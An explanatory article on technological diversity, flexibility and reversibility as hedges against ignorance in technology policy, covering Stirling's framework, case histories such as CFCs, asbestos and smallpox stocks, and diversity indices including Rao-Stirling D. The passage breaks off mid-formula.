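# Technological diversity, flexibility and reversibility as hedges against ignorance

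## What ignorance is and how the three hedges respond to it

Technological diversity, flexibility and reversibility are three ways of preparing for failures that nobody has foreseen. Diversity means meeting a need with several different technologies instead of one, flexibility means keeping the ability to change course, and reversibility means favoring commitments that a society can undo. Researchers in energy policy, chemical regulation and research funding recommend these hedges because some technologies turn out to cause kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, and nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has imagined.

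The idea has two older roots. The first is the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. The second is the precautionary principle, which supports acting against a suspected harm before it is proven. It began in German environmental policy in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, "foresight principle"). Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has combined the two, most accessibly in *Keep it complex* (2010), a commentary in *Nature*.

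### Four states of knowledge

Stirling's scheme distinguishes four states of knowledge, according to whether the people making a decision know what could happen and whether they know how likely each outcome is. In everyday speech, people call all four "uncertainty".

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and have well-founded probabilities for them. Airline safety is an example because there have been enough flights to estimate the probability of an accident from the accident record.

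*Uncertainty*, in Knight's narrow sense, means that people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a review of 14 hazards, gives the example of antibiotics in animal feed. From 1969 regulators knew that the practice might make human infections harder to treat, but they could not say how likely that was. Analysts often calculate in such cases anyway. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which gave tiny error ranges or none. Their results differ by several orders of magnitude, enough to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

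*Ambiguity* is the state in which people disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them. With genetically modified crops, for example, one expert asks whether the crop is safe, another whether it is worse than present farming, and another what the best way to grow food would be. More data will not settle their dispute, because they are answering different questions. Ambiguity is the least settled part of the scheme. Stirling's earlier working paper, *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, had "fuzziness" in its place, meaning outcomes without sharp boundaries between them, which can be handled with a branch of mathematics called fuzzy logic.

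*Ignorance* means that people know neither all the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used for decades as coolants and spray propellants. Nobody had considered an ozone hole a possible outcome until 1974, when scientists proposed how CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

These states describe what people know at a given date, so one technology can pass through several of them. The European Environment Agency classifies the link between asbestos and the cancer mesothelioma as a case of ignorance before 1959 and of risk from 1965.

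The right response also depends on who is ignorant. In *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the 2001 cases together, the European Environment Agency separates "societal" ignorance, where nobody has the information, from "institutional" ignorance, where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. Most of its cases include the institutional kind. Doctors, for example, had documented the harm from asbestos dust decades before governments acted. A hedge against the unknown is an odd remedy when decision-makers could instead listen to the people who already know. Societal ignorance is harder to treat. For this, the agency recommends research together with more diverse, adaptable and flexible technologies. Research alone may not be enough, because more data can make a system look less predictable, as happened when Canadian scientists added biological data to a model of how fish species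 interact.

### Why the usual methods need a list

An expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. For an option *a* and a list of *n* outcomes:

EV(*a*) = p₁v₁(*a*) + p₂v₂(*a*) + … + pₙvₙ(*a*), where p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1

The problem comes from the condition on the right, which requires the probabilities of the listed outcomes to sum to one. Any unlisted outcome therefore gets a probability of zero, even though nobody judged it to be impossible.

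Scenario analysis does not use probabilities. The analyst describes several ways the future might go and checks how each option would fare in each, so the method covers only futures that someone has thought of.

Worst-case rules also require no probabilities. The best known, maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. A related rule, minimax regret, compares what each option yields with what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Both rules consider only outcomes that have already been identified, so they can fail badly when a serious one is missing, as the case of CFCs shows. The European Environment Agency notes that CFCs were almost inert in normal use and, by the usual measures, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. A regulator who compared the worst outcomes then known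 could well have chosen CFCs out of caution.

Adding a line for "something else" does not repair the list, because an analyst would have to give it a value under each option, and nobody knows those values. Stirling concludes that probability theory, scenario analysis and simple decision rules such as maximin all fail under ignorance.

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief that a person can hold about any event, dispute this boundary. *Presbyter takes Knight*, a paper built around a model of insurance claims, argues that Bayesian methods suffice for decisions under Knight's uncertainty and fail only where the space of possibilities is nonmeasurable.

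Even when the list of outcomes is incomplete, people can learn a lot about the options. Stirling argues that describing the available technologies is much easier than describing every possible future. Nobody in 1950 could have foreseen the ozone hole, but people could have known that CFCs were artificial, would last a long time and would spread everywhere. The European Environment Agency points out that this was enough to work out that any problem would take many years to go away. Plenty of long-lived substances do no harm, so persistence is weak evidence that a surprise is coming, though it is good evidence of how long people would have to live with one.

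People can also investigate other features of a technology before any harm appears, such as how many people depend on it and what it would cost to stop using it. The three hedges work by changing these features.

### Diversity, flexibility and reversibility

*Diversity* is the degree to which a system relies on several different kinds of thing. It combines variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the system relies on them) and disparity (how different they are from one another). When a surprise comes, diversity has already limited how much of the system is exposed to it.

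Suppose a country divides its cooling equally among three refrigerants, and each has the same unknown chance *q* of a hidden flaw that would make it unusable, independently of the others. On average the country will lose a share *q* of its cooling, as it would with a single refrigerant, but the chance of losing all of it falls from *q* to *q*³. If *q* is 10 percent, the chance of losing all cooling falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, while the chance that at least one refrigerant fails rises from 10 percent to about 27 percent.

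So diversity makes surprises smaller but more frequent. This is worthwhile when losing everything is more than three times as bad as losing a third, or when the surviving refrigerants can fill in for the one that failed, but not if every failure adds a large fixed loss, whatever its size. Diversity lowers the chance of total loss for any value of *q* between zero and one, so it can be used under ignorance, without knowing *q*. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the flaws are independent, because three refrigerants with the same hidden flaw would fail together.

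*Flexibility* is the ability to switch to another course at acceptable cost after making a choice. It helps once a surprise has occurred. Examples include contracts that can be ended early, machines that accept more than one input, and staff who know how to run the alternative. Option contracts, which give the holder a right to trade later without a duty to do so, are an old form of flexibility. Stirling notes that people were buying them before anyone had a theory of probability.

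Diversity often brings flexibility, because expanding a rival product that is already on the market takes less time than inventing one. But a country with three refrigerants is hardly flexible at all if each is tied to its own machines and to thirty-year contracts. A country can also be flexible without being diverse, for example if it uses a single refrigerant but can refit all its machines in a year.

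*Reversibility* is the ability to undo a commitment and return to something close to the earlier position. Like flexibility, it is used after the surprise, but flexibility is the ability to take a new course. A country that switches from CFCs to a substitute has shown flexibility, but it cannot recover the gas it has already released. A hospital that can return a leased scanner but has no other scanner to use has reversibility without flexibility.

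Stirling ends *Keep it complex* with similar questions. How reversible are a path's effects if it later proves to be a mistake? How flexible are the industrial and institutional commitments behind it? What part might the deliberate pursuit of diverse approaches play? Undoing a commitment may not undo its effects, since canceling a contract can end the commitment completely but leave the pollution in place.

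### The case for diversity

Diversity has attracted more argument than the other two hedges, partly because people want it for several reasons at once. Stirling gives four.

The refrigerant example illustrates hedging against ignorance. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, whom Stirling quotes, concluded that governments should ordinarily avoid championing a single technology, such as nuclear power, and instead manage a deliberately diversified research portfolio.

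Diversity may also foster innovation. Several studies that Stirling cites found that the growth of cities is associated more with a mix of industries than with concentration in one. But research on regional economies in northern Italy and eastern Europe suggested that too much "noisy" diversity can stop an economy from selecting what works.

Lock-in occurs when past adoption makes a technology hard to leave, even if a better one exists. Keeping several technologies available reduces lock-in because users have alternatives to switch to.

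Finally, a mix of technologies can accommodate people with different values. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into one social ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Groups that will never agree on the best technology may still accept a portfolio that gives each of them something.

Hedging against ignorance and reducing lock-in are the main concern here because they directly affect what happens when a technology fails unexpectedly. Both involve trade-offs. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), Stirling points out that deliberate diversification means including options that otherwise look worse, a sacrifice known as the diversity premium. The appeal of the word "diversity" also makes it useful for special pleading. Stirling cites the debate over Britain's nuclear industry during electricity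 privatization as a good example of a struggling technology being defended on grounds of diversity.

Diversity entered official advice through the seventh of the European Environment Agency's twelve lessons of 2001. It calls on policymakers to compare any technology they are assessing with other ways of meeting the same need. It also asks them to encourage a wider mix of technologies that are sturdier and easier to adapt, so that surprises cost less and innovation brings greater benefits. The agency argues that the surprises from asbestos, CFCs and PCBs (a family of long-lived industrial chemicals) were enormous because each had a near-monopoly worldwide, and that they would have been smaller with several competing technologies.

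That is plausible and agrees with the arithmetic above, but the evidence is weaker than 14 case histories might suggest. The agency chose cases in which there was a hazard to study, so they can show that a monopoly spread the harm widely but not how often a diversified industry produces surprises of its own. The lesson is also not independent support for Stirling's scheme, because the agency took its initial framing from a European project that Stirling had written up, and Stirling contributed to the volume.

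The European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reprinted the twelve lessons and added new cases, including leaded petrol. Its conclusions added that following several paths at once lets a society abandon one that turns out to be dangerous, which ties diversity to flexibility. They also argued that monopolies had made the harm last longer as well as spread further. The market prices of asbestos, CFCs, PCBs and leaded petrol did not include the damage they caused, and these low prices held back substitutes. A handful of people made the key decisions about leaded petrol in the United States in 1925, and the phase-out came some 60 years later.

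The 2013 volume also argues from irreversible harm. If regulators restrict a technology and later research clears it, they can lift the restriction, and society has lost some years of benefit. If they do nothing and the research confirms the danger, the damage may be permanent. The European Environment Agency concludes that more false alarms are worth accepting, and adds that a review of 88 alleged false alarms confirmed only four as false. The argument depends on a restriction being easy to cancel, which isn't always so. A ban can disperse the researchers in a field or close the only factory with the know-how to make a product, and the agency had conceded in 2001 that too much precaution means losing innovations and whole lines of scientific inquiry.

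## Deciding which hedge fits the choice

A hedge that works against one kind of surprise can be useless or even harmful against another. Whether diversity will help depends mostly on how harm adds up across the options and whether people can contain a failure in one of them. Whether flexibility will help depends mostly on how long a failure takes to show, compared with how long the technology takes to scale up. For reversibility, it depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the deployment and whether its effects would then go away.

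### How harm adds up

If the refrigerant example is changed to four equal technologies, each with an independent 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance of losing everything falls from 10 percent with one technology to 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. But the chance that at least one fails rises from 10 percent to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The average share lost is 10 percent in both cases.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a partial loss is. Let *s* be the share that fails and *L*(*s*) the resulting loss, on a scale where losing everything counts as 1. The average loss is then:

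| How losses grow | *L*(*s*) | One technology | Four technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the share that fails | *s*² | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| In proportion to the share that fails | *s* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Any failure is a full disaster | 1 whenever *s* > 0 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The square is only an illustration, in which losing a quarter of the system does a sixteenth of the damage of losing all of it. The pattern doesn't depend on the 10 percent chance of a flaw either. As long as the chance is the same for every technology, diversity lowers the average loss in the top row, doesn't change it in the middle row and raises it in the bottom row. People therefore need to know which row describes their situation.

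Electricity supply belongs in the top row. If one of four sources fails, operators can run the others harder and ask factories to cut back, but if all four fail, the water pumps stop too. Stirling, drawing on the International Energy Agency, explains that diversity reduces the effect of losing any one source and that the remaining sources offer ways to replace it.

Cigarettes nearly fit the middle row. Most of the illness falls on the smoker, and one smoker's cancer does not make another's worse. Suppose there are four kinds of filter, each with a 10 percent chance of a hidden hazard. The average number of extra illnesses would be the same whether smokers divided themselves equally among the four or all used one. Dividing would make the total vary less, but that only matters to someone who thinks a large wave of illness is worse than the sum of its cases, and that view would put the problem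 in the top row.

Stocks of the smallpox virus are an example of the bottom row. Laboratories kept samples to compare with suspicious specimens, and as the disease disappeared in the 1970s, each stock became a possible source of its return. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's history of the eradication campaign, explains that the risk of an escape would fall if fewer laboratories held the virus. Spreading the stocks over more laboratories would have hedged only against losing the virus. In 1975 the organization wrote to governments and to 823 laboratories, and found that 75 laboratories held the virus. By the end of 1983 only two did, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow.

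One technology can belong in two rows, because a country can lose the service it provides or be harmed by it. A country that divides its nuclear power among four reactor designs loses less electricity if a flaw shuts down one of them. But if a single accident would turn the public against all reactors, using four designs increases the number of ways such an accident could happen.

Pollution is harder to place. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, put it in the top row. They point out that a ten-meter fall does more than ten times the harm of a one-meter fall, and that many small doses of a painkiller may do little harm where one large dose does permanent damage. They therefore recommend spreading pollution over many unrelated substances, a version of the "1/n rule" by which an investor puts equal sums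 into *n* funds. But Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, want society to use chemicals for fewer purposes, because regulators already face more substances than they can assess.

Each side can be right about different substances. If substances break down quickly and are harmless in small doses, dividing the load among several of them can keep every dose below the harmful level. If a substance hardly breaks down, its concentration rises for as long as people release it, and each additional substance of this kind adds another chance of lasting harm that nobody foresaw.

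### Whether people can contain a failure

The table's top two rows assume that a failed technology disables only its own share of the system, but each failure might also have some chance of spreading to everything else. If each technology has a 10 percent chance of a flaw, relying on four is more likely to end in total loss than relying on one once the chance of spreading exceeds about 26 percent. For small chances of a flaw, this threshold is close to one divided by the number of technologies, so with ten technologies it is about 10 percent. A society that divides its reliance among more technologies therefore has to be better at keeping failures from spreading.

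Taleb and colleagues base their advice on whether harm stays local or spreads. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power in small quantities, because the damage from an accident would be far less than global and researchers have studied the hazards extensively. They would put severe limits on genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and spread their altered genes irreversibly.

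The crossbreeding argument concerns only how far a gene can spread, and a gene can spread widely without doing any harm. To justify a near-ban, Taleb and colleagues also treat irreversible global ruin as infinitely harmful, so that any probability of it above zero outweighs any benefit. But a critic could use the same reasoning against the ban by assigning some tiny probability to a global famine that only the banned crops would have prevented. With infinite harm on both sides, the calculation can no longer rank the options.

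Their point about repetition is stronger. If each of 10,000 independent gambles carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance that at least one ends in ruin is about 63 percent. A regulator who approves uncontainable technologies one at a time, each at odds that look acceptable, may end up with a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

People can also improve containment. In 1969 the World Health Organization's suggested layout for a smallpox laboratory was little more than a separate room with a vestibule. By 1977 its experts called for sterilized air and waste, sealed gloveboxes and strict control of entry. The new laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow took more than three years to build and test, an effort that would have been hard to repeat at 75 sites.

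Containment can also work after an escape. In 1978, health services stopped a laboratory-associated smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, about ten months after the last known natural case. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* concludes that health services could readily contain another accidental case. The bottom row therefore overstates the danger from a single escape, at least while vaccine and working health services are available.

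### How long a failure takes to show

Flexibility helps only after someone notices a problem. People remain exposed to a harmful technology for the time the harm takes to show plus the time they take to switch, and flexibility shortens only the switch. If harm shows after one year and switching takes ten, cutting the switch to one year reduces the exposure from eleven years to two. If harm takes 40 years to show, the same improvement reduces the exposure only from 50 years to 41.

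A long delay before harm appears is worse when use is growing. Suppose the use of a product doubles every five years and illness appears 20 years after exposure. When doctors see the first cases, use is already 16 times what it was when those patients were exposed, and most of the illness is still to come.

PFOA is one of the PFASs, a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds. Scheringer and colleagues note that it was officially identified as a human carcinogen only in 2024, 75 years after it entered the market. The ignorance did not last that long, because there were strong warnings about PFASs well before 2024, and Scheringer and colleagues blame the delay more on the political process than on any lack of science. Their account still explains why flexibility fades. Regulators wait for "significant risks", which become visible only after years of heavy use, and by then so many products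 rely on the chemical that dropping it is slow and expensive.

If harm may take decades to appear, a society needs protection that is already in place when it is discovered. Diversity can provide this protection when losses grow faster than the share that fails. Slower expansion can also provide it. If use in the example above had stayed level for the first 20 years, the product would have had a sixteenth as many users when the first cases appeared.

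### Whether anyone can undo the deployment

How long pollution outlasts a ban depends on how fast the substance breaks down. If it has a half-life of *h* years, the fraction left *t* years after releases stop is 2^(−*t*/*h*). After ten years, 99.9 percent of a substance with a one-year half-life is gone, but only 13 percent of one with a 50-year half-life. Gee (2014), in a presentation on the lessons of PCBs, adds that PCBs also build up in living things and travel long distances. Together with persistence, these properties ensure widespread contamination long after a ban.

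The replacements for CFCs show that a society can keep switching technologies without restoring the original conditions. Scheringer and colleagues describe how industry moved to substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and then to a newer group, the hydrofluoroolefins. These break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which is extremely persistent and falls in rain.

Harm that reproduces is worse in principle, because it can keep growing after the releases stop. A persistent chemical at least declines, however slowly, whereas an invasive organism or a virus can start again from a few survivors. Smallpox is an exception, since people eradicated it worldwide. But they had an effective vaccine, the disease spread fairly slowly through face-to-face contact, and the virus had no animal host to survive in. A self-spreading technology with a wild host and no countermeasure would have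 none of these advantages.

Removing a hazard can be hard to undo. Destroying the last smallpox stocks would end the risk of an escape from the two laboratories known to hold them, but it would also end research on the live virus. WHO records that its member states decided in 1996 to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but then kept them temporarily for further research. Even destruction might not be final. In 1987, *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* said that molecular biologists could, with considerable effort, rebuild the virus from cloned pieces of its DNA.

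### Whether ignorance undercuts the choice

One objection is that people who do not know how a technology might fail also cannot know whether the failure will spread, how long it will last or how its harm will add up, so they lack the facts they need to choose a hedge this way.

Taleb and colleagues reply that analysts can establish whether a risk is systemic by studying how the parts of a system connect, without knowing what the harm will be. In chemistry, for example, a researcher named Goldman, who was studying how enzymes break the bonds between carbon and halogens such as fluorine, warned in 1972 that the stability of the carbon–fluorine bond and the growing use of fluorocarbons in aerosols and refrigerants posed at least a potential threat to the environment. Goldman did not mention ozone, and the ozone hypothesis came two years later, but the stability Goldman pointed to is what lets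 CFCs survive long enough to reach the upper atmosphere.

Like persistence, a wide reach is only weak evidence of danger, and people can imagine a disaster for anything. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology, Hansson (2005) calls an argument that rests only on such an imagined disaster a "mere possibility argument" and proposes two tests for it. The first is whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that is equally or more important. Tiny drug carriers might prove toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. The second is whether the feared result is just as plausible without the technology. The fear of a "nano divide" between rich and poor fails this test, because any useful new technology could produce one. For arguments that survive both tests, Hansson suggests considering whether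 the technology is novel, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems in balance. People can judge much of this before they know of any specific harm.

The reply works better for some of the four questions than for others. Chemists can measure how long a substance lasts and biologists can check whether an organism breeds in the wild, so reach and reversibility can often be studied in advance. Engineers can also work out what losing a quarter of the electricity supply would do, whatever the cause. It is much harder to judge how the damage from an unknown flaw would add up, as the dispute over pollutants shows. The delay is harder still to judge because it depends on the flaw itself, but a society knows how fast it is scaling up and can choose to go slower.

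It is also harder to show that a hazard is contained than to show that it can spread. One known route is enough to show spread, but showing containment requires ruling out every route, and ignorance means that nobody has the full list. The smallpox campaign ran into this problem. Several virologists told the World Health Organization in good faith that they had no virus, and later found some. In northern China, variolators, who infected people with smallpox material to make them immune, had kept their supplies in sealed jars with honey. This practice caused outbreaks in the 1960s, the first about six years after the region's last reported cases, and the organization did not learn of them until 1984. Evidence of containment therefore deserves less trust than evidence of spread, and someone should check it again whenever a deployment grows or moves to a new place.

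## Measuring how diverse a set of technologies is

The examples so far mostly divided a need equally among technologies with unrelated flaws. In practice, a country may get most of its electricity from one source and a little from several others, and some of those sources may be nearly the same thing under different names. Comparing the diversity of two such systems requires a measure that combines variety (the number of kinds), balance (how even their shares are) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another).

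### Variety, balance and disparity

Variety is the easiest of the three to measure, but also the easiest to get wrong. Stirling compares an electricity system that runs equally on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas with one that runs equally on coal, nuclear power and renewables. The first system has more variety, but Stirling judges it less diverse. Many people use "lignite" and "brown coal" for the same fuel, so counting both can overstate variety. The opposite mistake is to count "renewable energy" as one kind when it may include wind, sunlight, tides and landfill gas.

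A count of kinds also leaves out balance. A market split equally among four options has the same variety as one in which a single option holds 99 percent and three others share the rest, but the second market depends almost entirely on one option. Balance is not enough by itself either, because two technologies at 50 percent each are as balanced as ten at 10 percent each.

In a 1998 working paper, Stirling shows why disparity matters, using the example of a system with 70 percent deep-mined hard coal, 20 percent open-cast hard coal and 10 percent brown coal. Replacing the two smaller sources with nuclear power and wind makes the system much more diverse without changing its variety or balance. Disparity is also inadequate as a measure by itself. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed an index of biodiversity based only on the differences between species, so its value is the same whether a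 rare species survives as one animal or as a thriving population.

Diversity therefore requires all three properties. They also depend on one another, because counting kinds requires first deciding how different two things must be to count as separate kinds. Researchers in other fields have adopted the same three properties, but *The mosaic of science*, a study of research groups in Colombia, notes that they still do not agree on how to define diversity.

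### Indices of variety and balance

The two best-known indices combine variety and balance and leave out disparity. If pᵢ is the share of option *i*, they are:

Shannon: H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Simpson: S = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Shannon's index, which comes from information theory, measures how uncertain someone would be about which source produced a randomly chosen unit of electricity. Simpson's index, S, is the chance that two randomly chosen units come from the same source, so it falls as diversity rises. Many researchers therefore report 1 − S, which *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures* (2018) describes as the chance that two random draws belong to different categories. Economists call S the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and American regulators use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

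In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill showed that both indices belong to one family:

(p₁ᵃ + p₂ᵃ + … + pₙᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

With *a* = 0, the formula gives the number of options. As *a* approaches 1, it gives e^H, and with *a* = 2, it gives 1/S. The larger *a* is, the less small contributors count.

Stirling preferred Shannon to Simpson in 1998, partly because of a test on ten made-up systems. Changing the base of the logarithm in Shannon's formula never altered the systems' ranking, but changing the exponent in Simpson's from 2 to 3, 6 or 12 did. These changes aren't comparable, because a new base only changes the units, like switching from meters to feet, while a new exponent changes how much the small sources count. Choosing Shannon also fixes that weight, at *a* = 1.

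### Stirling's D

By 2007 Stirling had moved to a formula that extends Simpson's index to include disparity:

D = Σ dᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

The sum includes each pair of different options once, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between options *i* and *j*, which is zero if they are identical. The average distance between the sources of two randomly chosen units of electricity is 2D. When every distance is 1, D is half of 1 − S.

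The statistician C. R. Rao derived the same basic measure in 1982 and called it quadratic entropy. Stirling learned of this from a colleague only after a journal had accepted the 2007 paper, and credited Rao in an endnote. Researchers who study citations now call the measure Rao-Stirling diversity.

Three imaginary electricity portfolios illustrate how to measure diversity. X has three similar fuels in equal shares. Y has three very different sources in equal shares. Z has the same sources as Y, but one supplies 90 percent of the electricity.

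| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (%) | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 90, 5, 5 |
| Distance between any two | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shannon | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Simpson (lower is more diverse) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.074 |

For X, D is 3 × 0.2 × 1/9. For Z, it is 0.8 × (0.045 + 0.045 + 0.0025). The Shannon and Simpson indices are the same for X and Y because neither formula includes distance, but D is four times as high for Y.

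D is slightly higher for Z than for X. But Stirling writes that people "might reasonably" rank them the other way, judging a portfolio with 90 percent from one of three very different sources to be less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones.

Which ranking is better depends on the losses people fear. Suppose every source has the same chance *q* of failing, and suppose the distance between two sources is the chance that one survives when the other fails. The chance that both fail is then *q*(1 − dᵢⱼ). Adding this up over all pairs, including each source paired with itself, and weighting by the shares gives the average of the squared share lost:

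average of *s*² = *q*(1 − 2D)

This is the loss in the top row of the earlier table, where harm grows faster than the share that fails. It comes to 0.87*q* for X, 0.85*q* for Z and 0.47*q* for Y, so a society with losses of this kind should slightly prefer Z to X. But a society that mainly fears losing 90 percent or more of its supply should prefer X, because all three fuels would have to fail, which has a chance of at most 0.8*q*, whereas Z loses that much whenever its main source fails, which has a chance of *q*.

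### Exponents and criteria

Stirling's more general formula adds two exponents, so that people can give the properties different weights:

Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢpⱼ)^β

Setting an exponent to 0 turns its term into 1 and removes it from the sum.

| α | β | What remains | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Variety, as the number of pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Variety and balance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
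| 1 | 0 | Variety and disparity | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | All three, which is D | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.074 |

Values of α between 0 and 1 give distances some influence, but less than in D. If β stays at 1, X ranks above Z when α is below about 0.92. X would also rank above Z in D if the distance between X's fuels were 0.23 instead of 0.2. Stirling calls the formula a heuristic because no single setting is correct, and people can use it to see how far a ranking depends on their assumptions.

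Stirling chose the formula to meet ten criteria, which serve four purposes:

- **A zero point.** Diversity is zero if there is only one option, or if all the options are identical.
- **A direction.** Diversity rises with variety, with balance and with disparity when the other properties stay the same.
- **Independence from labels.** The formula accepts any view of which differences matter, and its value does not change when someone divides the same options into categories differently.
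- **Usefulness.** The formula is as simple as possible, shows its weights openly and can be combined with other qualities such as cost.

D improves on Shannon most clearly because it doesn't depend on how the fuels are labelled. Suppose a statistician splits one fuel in X into two identical halves, perhaps by listing coal from two similar mines separately. The shares become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and Shannon rises from 1.10 to 1.33, although the supply hasn't changed. D stays at 0.067 because the distance between the two halves is zero.

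Stirling writes that D meets the first seven criteria, but the information scientist Ronald Rousseau pointed out in *The repeat rate* (2018) that it fails the one on balance. For example, suppose two coal plants are at a distance of 0.1 from each other and a wind farm is at a distance of 0.8 from both. With equal shares, D is 0.189. If the wind farm supplies half and each coal plant a quarter, D rises to 0.206, although the shares are less even.

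No formula can both satisfy the criterion on balance and be independent of labels. Suppose a system is half coal and half wind, and someone relabels the coal as two identical fuels with a quarter each. Diversity should not change. The criterion on balance then requires diversity to rise if all three shares become a third. But under the original labels, that is a move from an even split to two-thirds coal and one-third wind, which the same criterion requires to lower diversity. For a hedge, it is better to keep independence from labels, because two identical coal plants are likely to fail together however they are labelled.

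### Where the distances come from

To find the distances, an analyst lists attributes, scores every technology on each one and treats the scores as coordinates. The distance between two technologies is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, as in ordinary geometry. An annex to Stirling's 2007 paper does this for 29 electricity options and 20 attributes, using made-up judgements for illustration. Some of the scores are:

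| Attribute | Weight | Existing coal | Existing nuclear | New wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 48 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fossil fuel | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated fuel chain | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear engineering | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limits on when it can run | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With all 20 attributes counted equally, existing coal is the same distance, 2.78, from existing nuclear and new wind. A newer kind of coal plant, which turns the coal into gas before burning it, is only 0.71 from existing coal. If the analyst multiplies each squared difference by the attribute's weight, nuclear is 9.6 from coal and wind is 11.1. Wind is then farther from coal than nuclear is, mainly because centralization has the largest weight and coal and nuclear plants are both centralized. Dividing every distance by the largest one would put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

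The unweighted tie is misleading for someone worried about failures. Coal and nuclear plants are both centralized, so an attack on large power stations could affect both. Coal and wind do not both score above zero on any attribute. The geometric formula counts only differences, so it treats two technologies that share a feature the same as two that both lack it.

The annex also shows why independence from labels matters in practice. Stirling lists ordinary land-based wind power in three rows because he assigned them different costs and limits, but all three have the same 20 scores, so D treats them as one source, while Shannon's index would count three.

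### Separating the three properties

Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objects that D cannot represent variety, balance and disparity separately because it has only two factors. The distance represents disparity, but the product of the shares has to represent both variety and balance. Leydesdorff also found it odd that, in a comparison of patents from 20 cities, Rotterdam scored higher (0.80) than Shanghai (0.78). When Leydesdorff measured the three properties separately and multiplied them, Shanghai came first and Rotterdam sixteenth.

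This is weak evidence for the new index. Nobody has an independent measure of how diverse Shanghai's patents are, so the test comes down to intuition. The new ranking was also almost the same as a ranking by the number of patent classes each city used, with a correlation of 0.997. And the formula contained a mistake: it multiplied by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so cities scored higher for having uneven shares. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, corrected it to:

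DIV = (*n*/*N*) × (1 − G) × average distance

Here *n* is the number of kinds in use, *N* is the number available and G is the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all shares are equal. If only three kinds are available, DIV is 0.20 for X, 0.80 for Y and 0.35 for Z, so the gap between Z and X is wider than under D. DIV also depends on how technologies are divided into kinds. Counting two identical halves of one of X's fuels as separate kinds lowers X's DIV from 0.20 to 0.14, if the number of available kinds rises to four. The three factors are still worth reporting side by side, because they show whether a low score comes from too few kinds, uneven shares or close resemblance.

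*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (Van Dam, 2019) identifies a deeper problem, that distances between pairs can hide how the members of a whole group resemble one another. Suppose three technologies each have three components. All three could have one component in common, or each pair could have a different component in common. In both cases, any two technologies have one component in common out of the five they use between them, so every distance is 0.8 and, with equal shares, D is 0.267.

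Van Dam's alternative divides the effective number of different components in the whole group by the average number within one technology. The result can be separated into variety, balance and disparity. It is 2.08 when all three technologies share one component and 1.89 when each pair shares a different one, because the first group has seven different components and the second has six.

For someone hedging against failure, that ranking can be backwards. If each component has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that disables every technology containing it, the chance of losing all three technologies is about 1 percent if all three share one component, and about 0.06 percent if each pair shares a different one. The average squared loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on how often pairs fail together. D is therefore adequate for that kind of loss, but neither measure captures the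 greater danger of losing everything.

Separating the properties does help to describe change over time. Van Dam applied the method to American census data from 1850 to 2010, treating the occupations in each industry as its components. The effective number of industries rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960 as employment spread across more industries. But the mixes of occupations in different industries became more similar, and the number adjusted for this overlap fell from about 10 in 1850 to about 4 in 2000. Van Dam notes that a different choice of features might have shown an increase.

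### Effective numbers

A value of 0.074 for D means little to most people. An effective number is easier to understand: it is the number of equally used, completely different technologies that would be just as diverse. Hill's formula gives effective numbers without disparity. *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes how Leinster and Cobbold extended it in 2012 to include similarity. If zᵢⱼ is the similarity between two options, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, their formula is:

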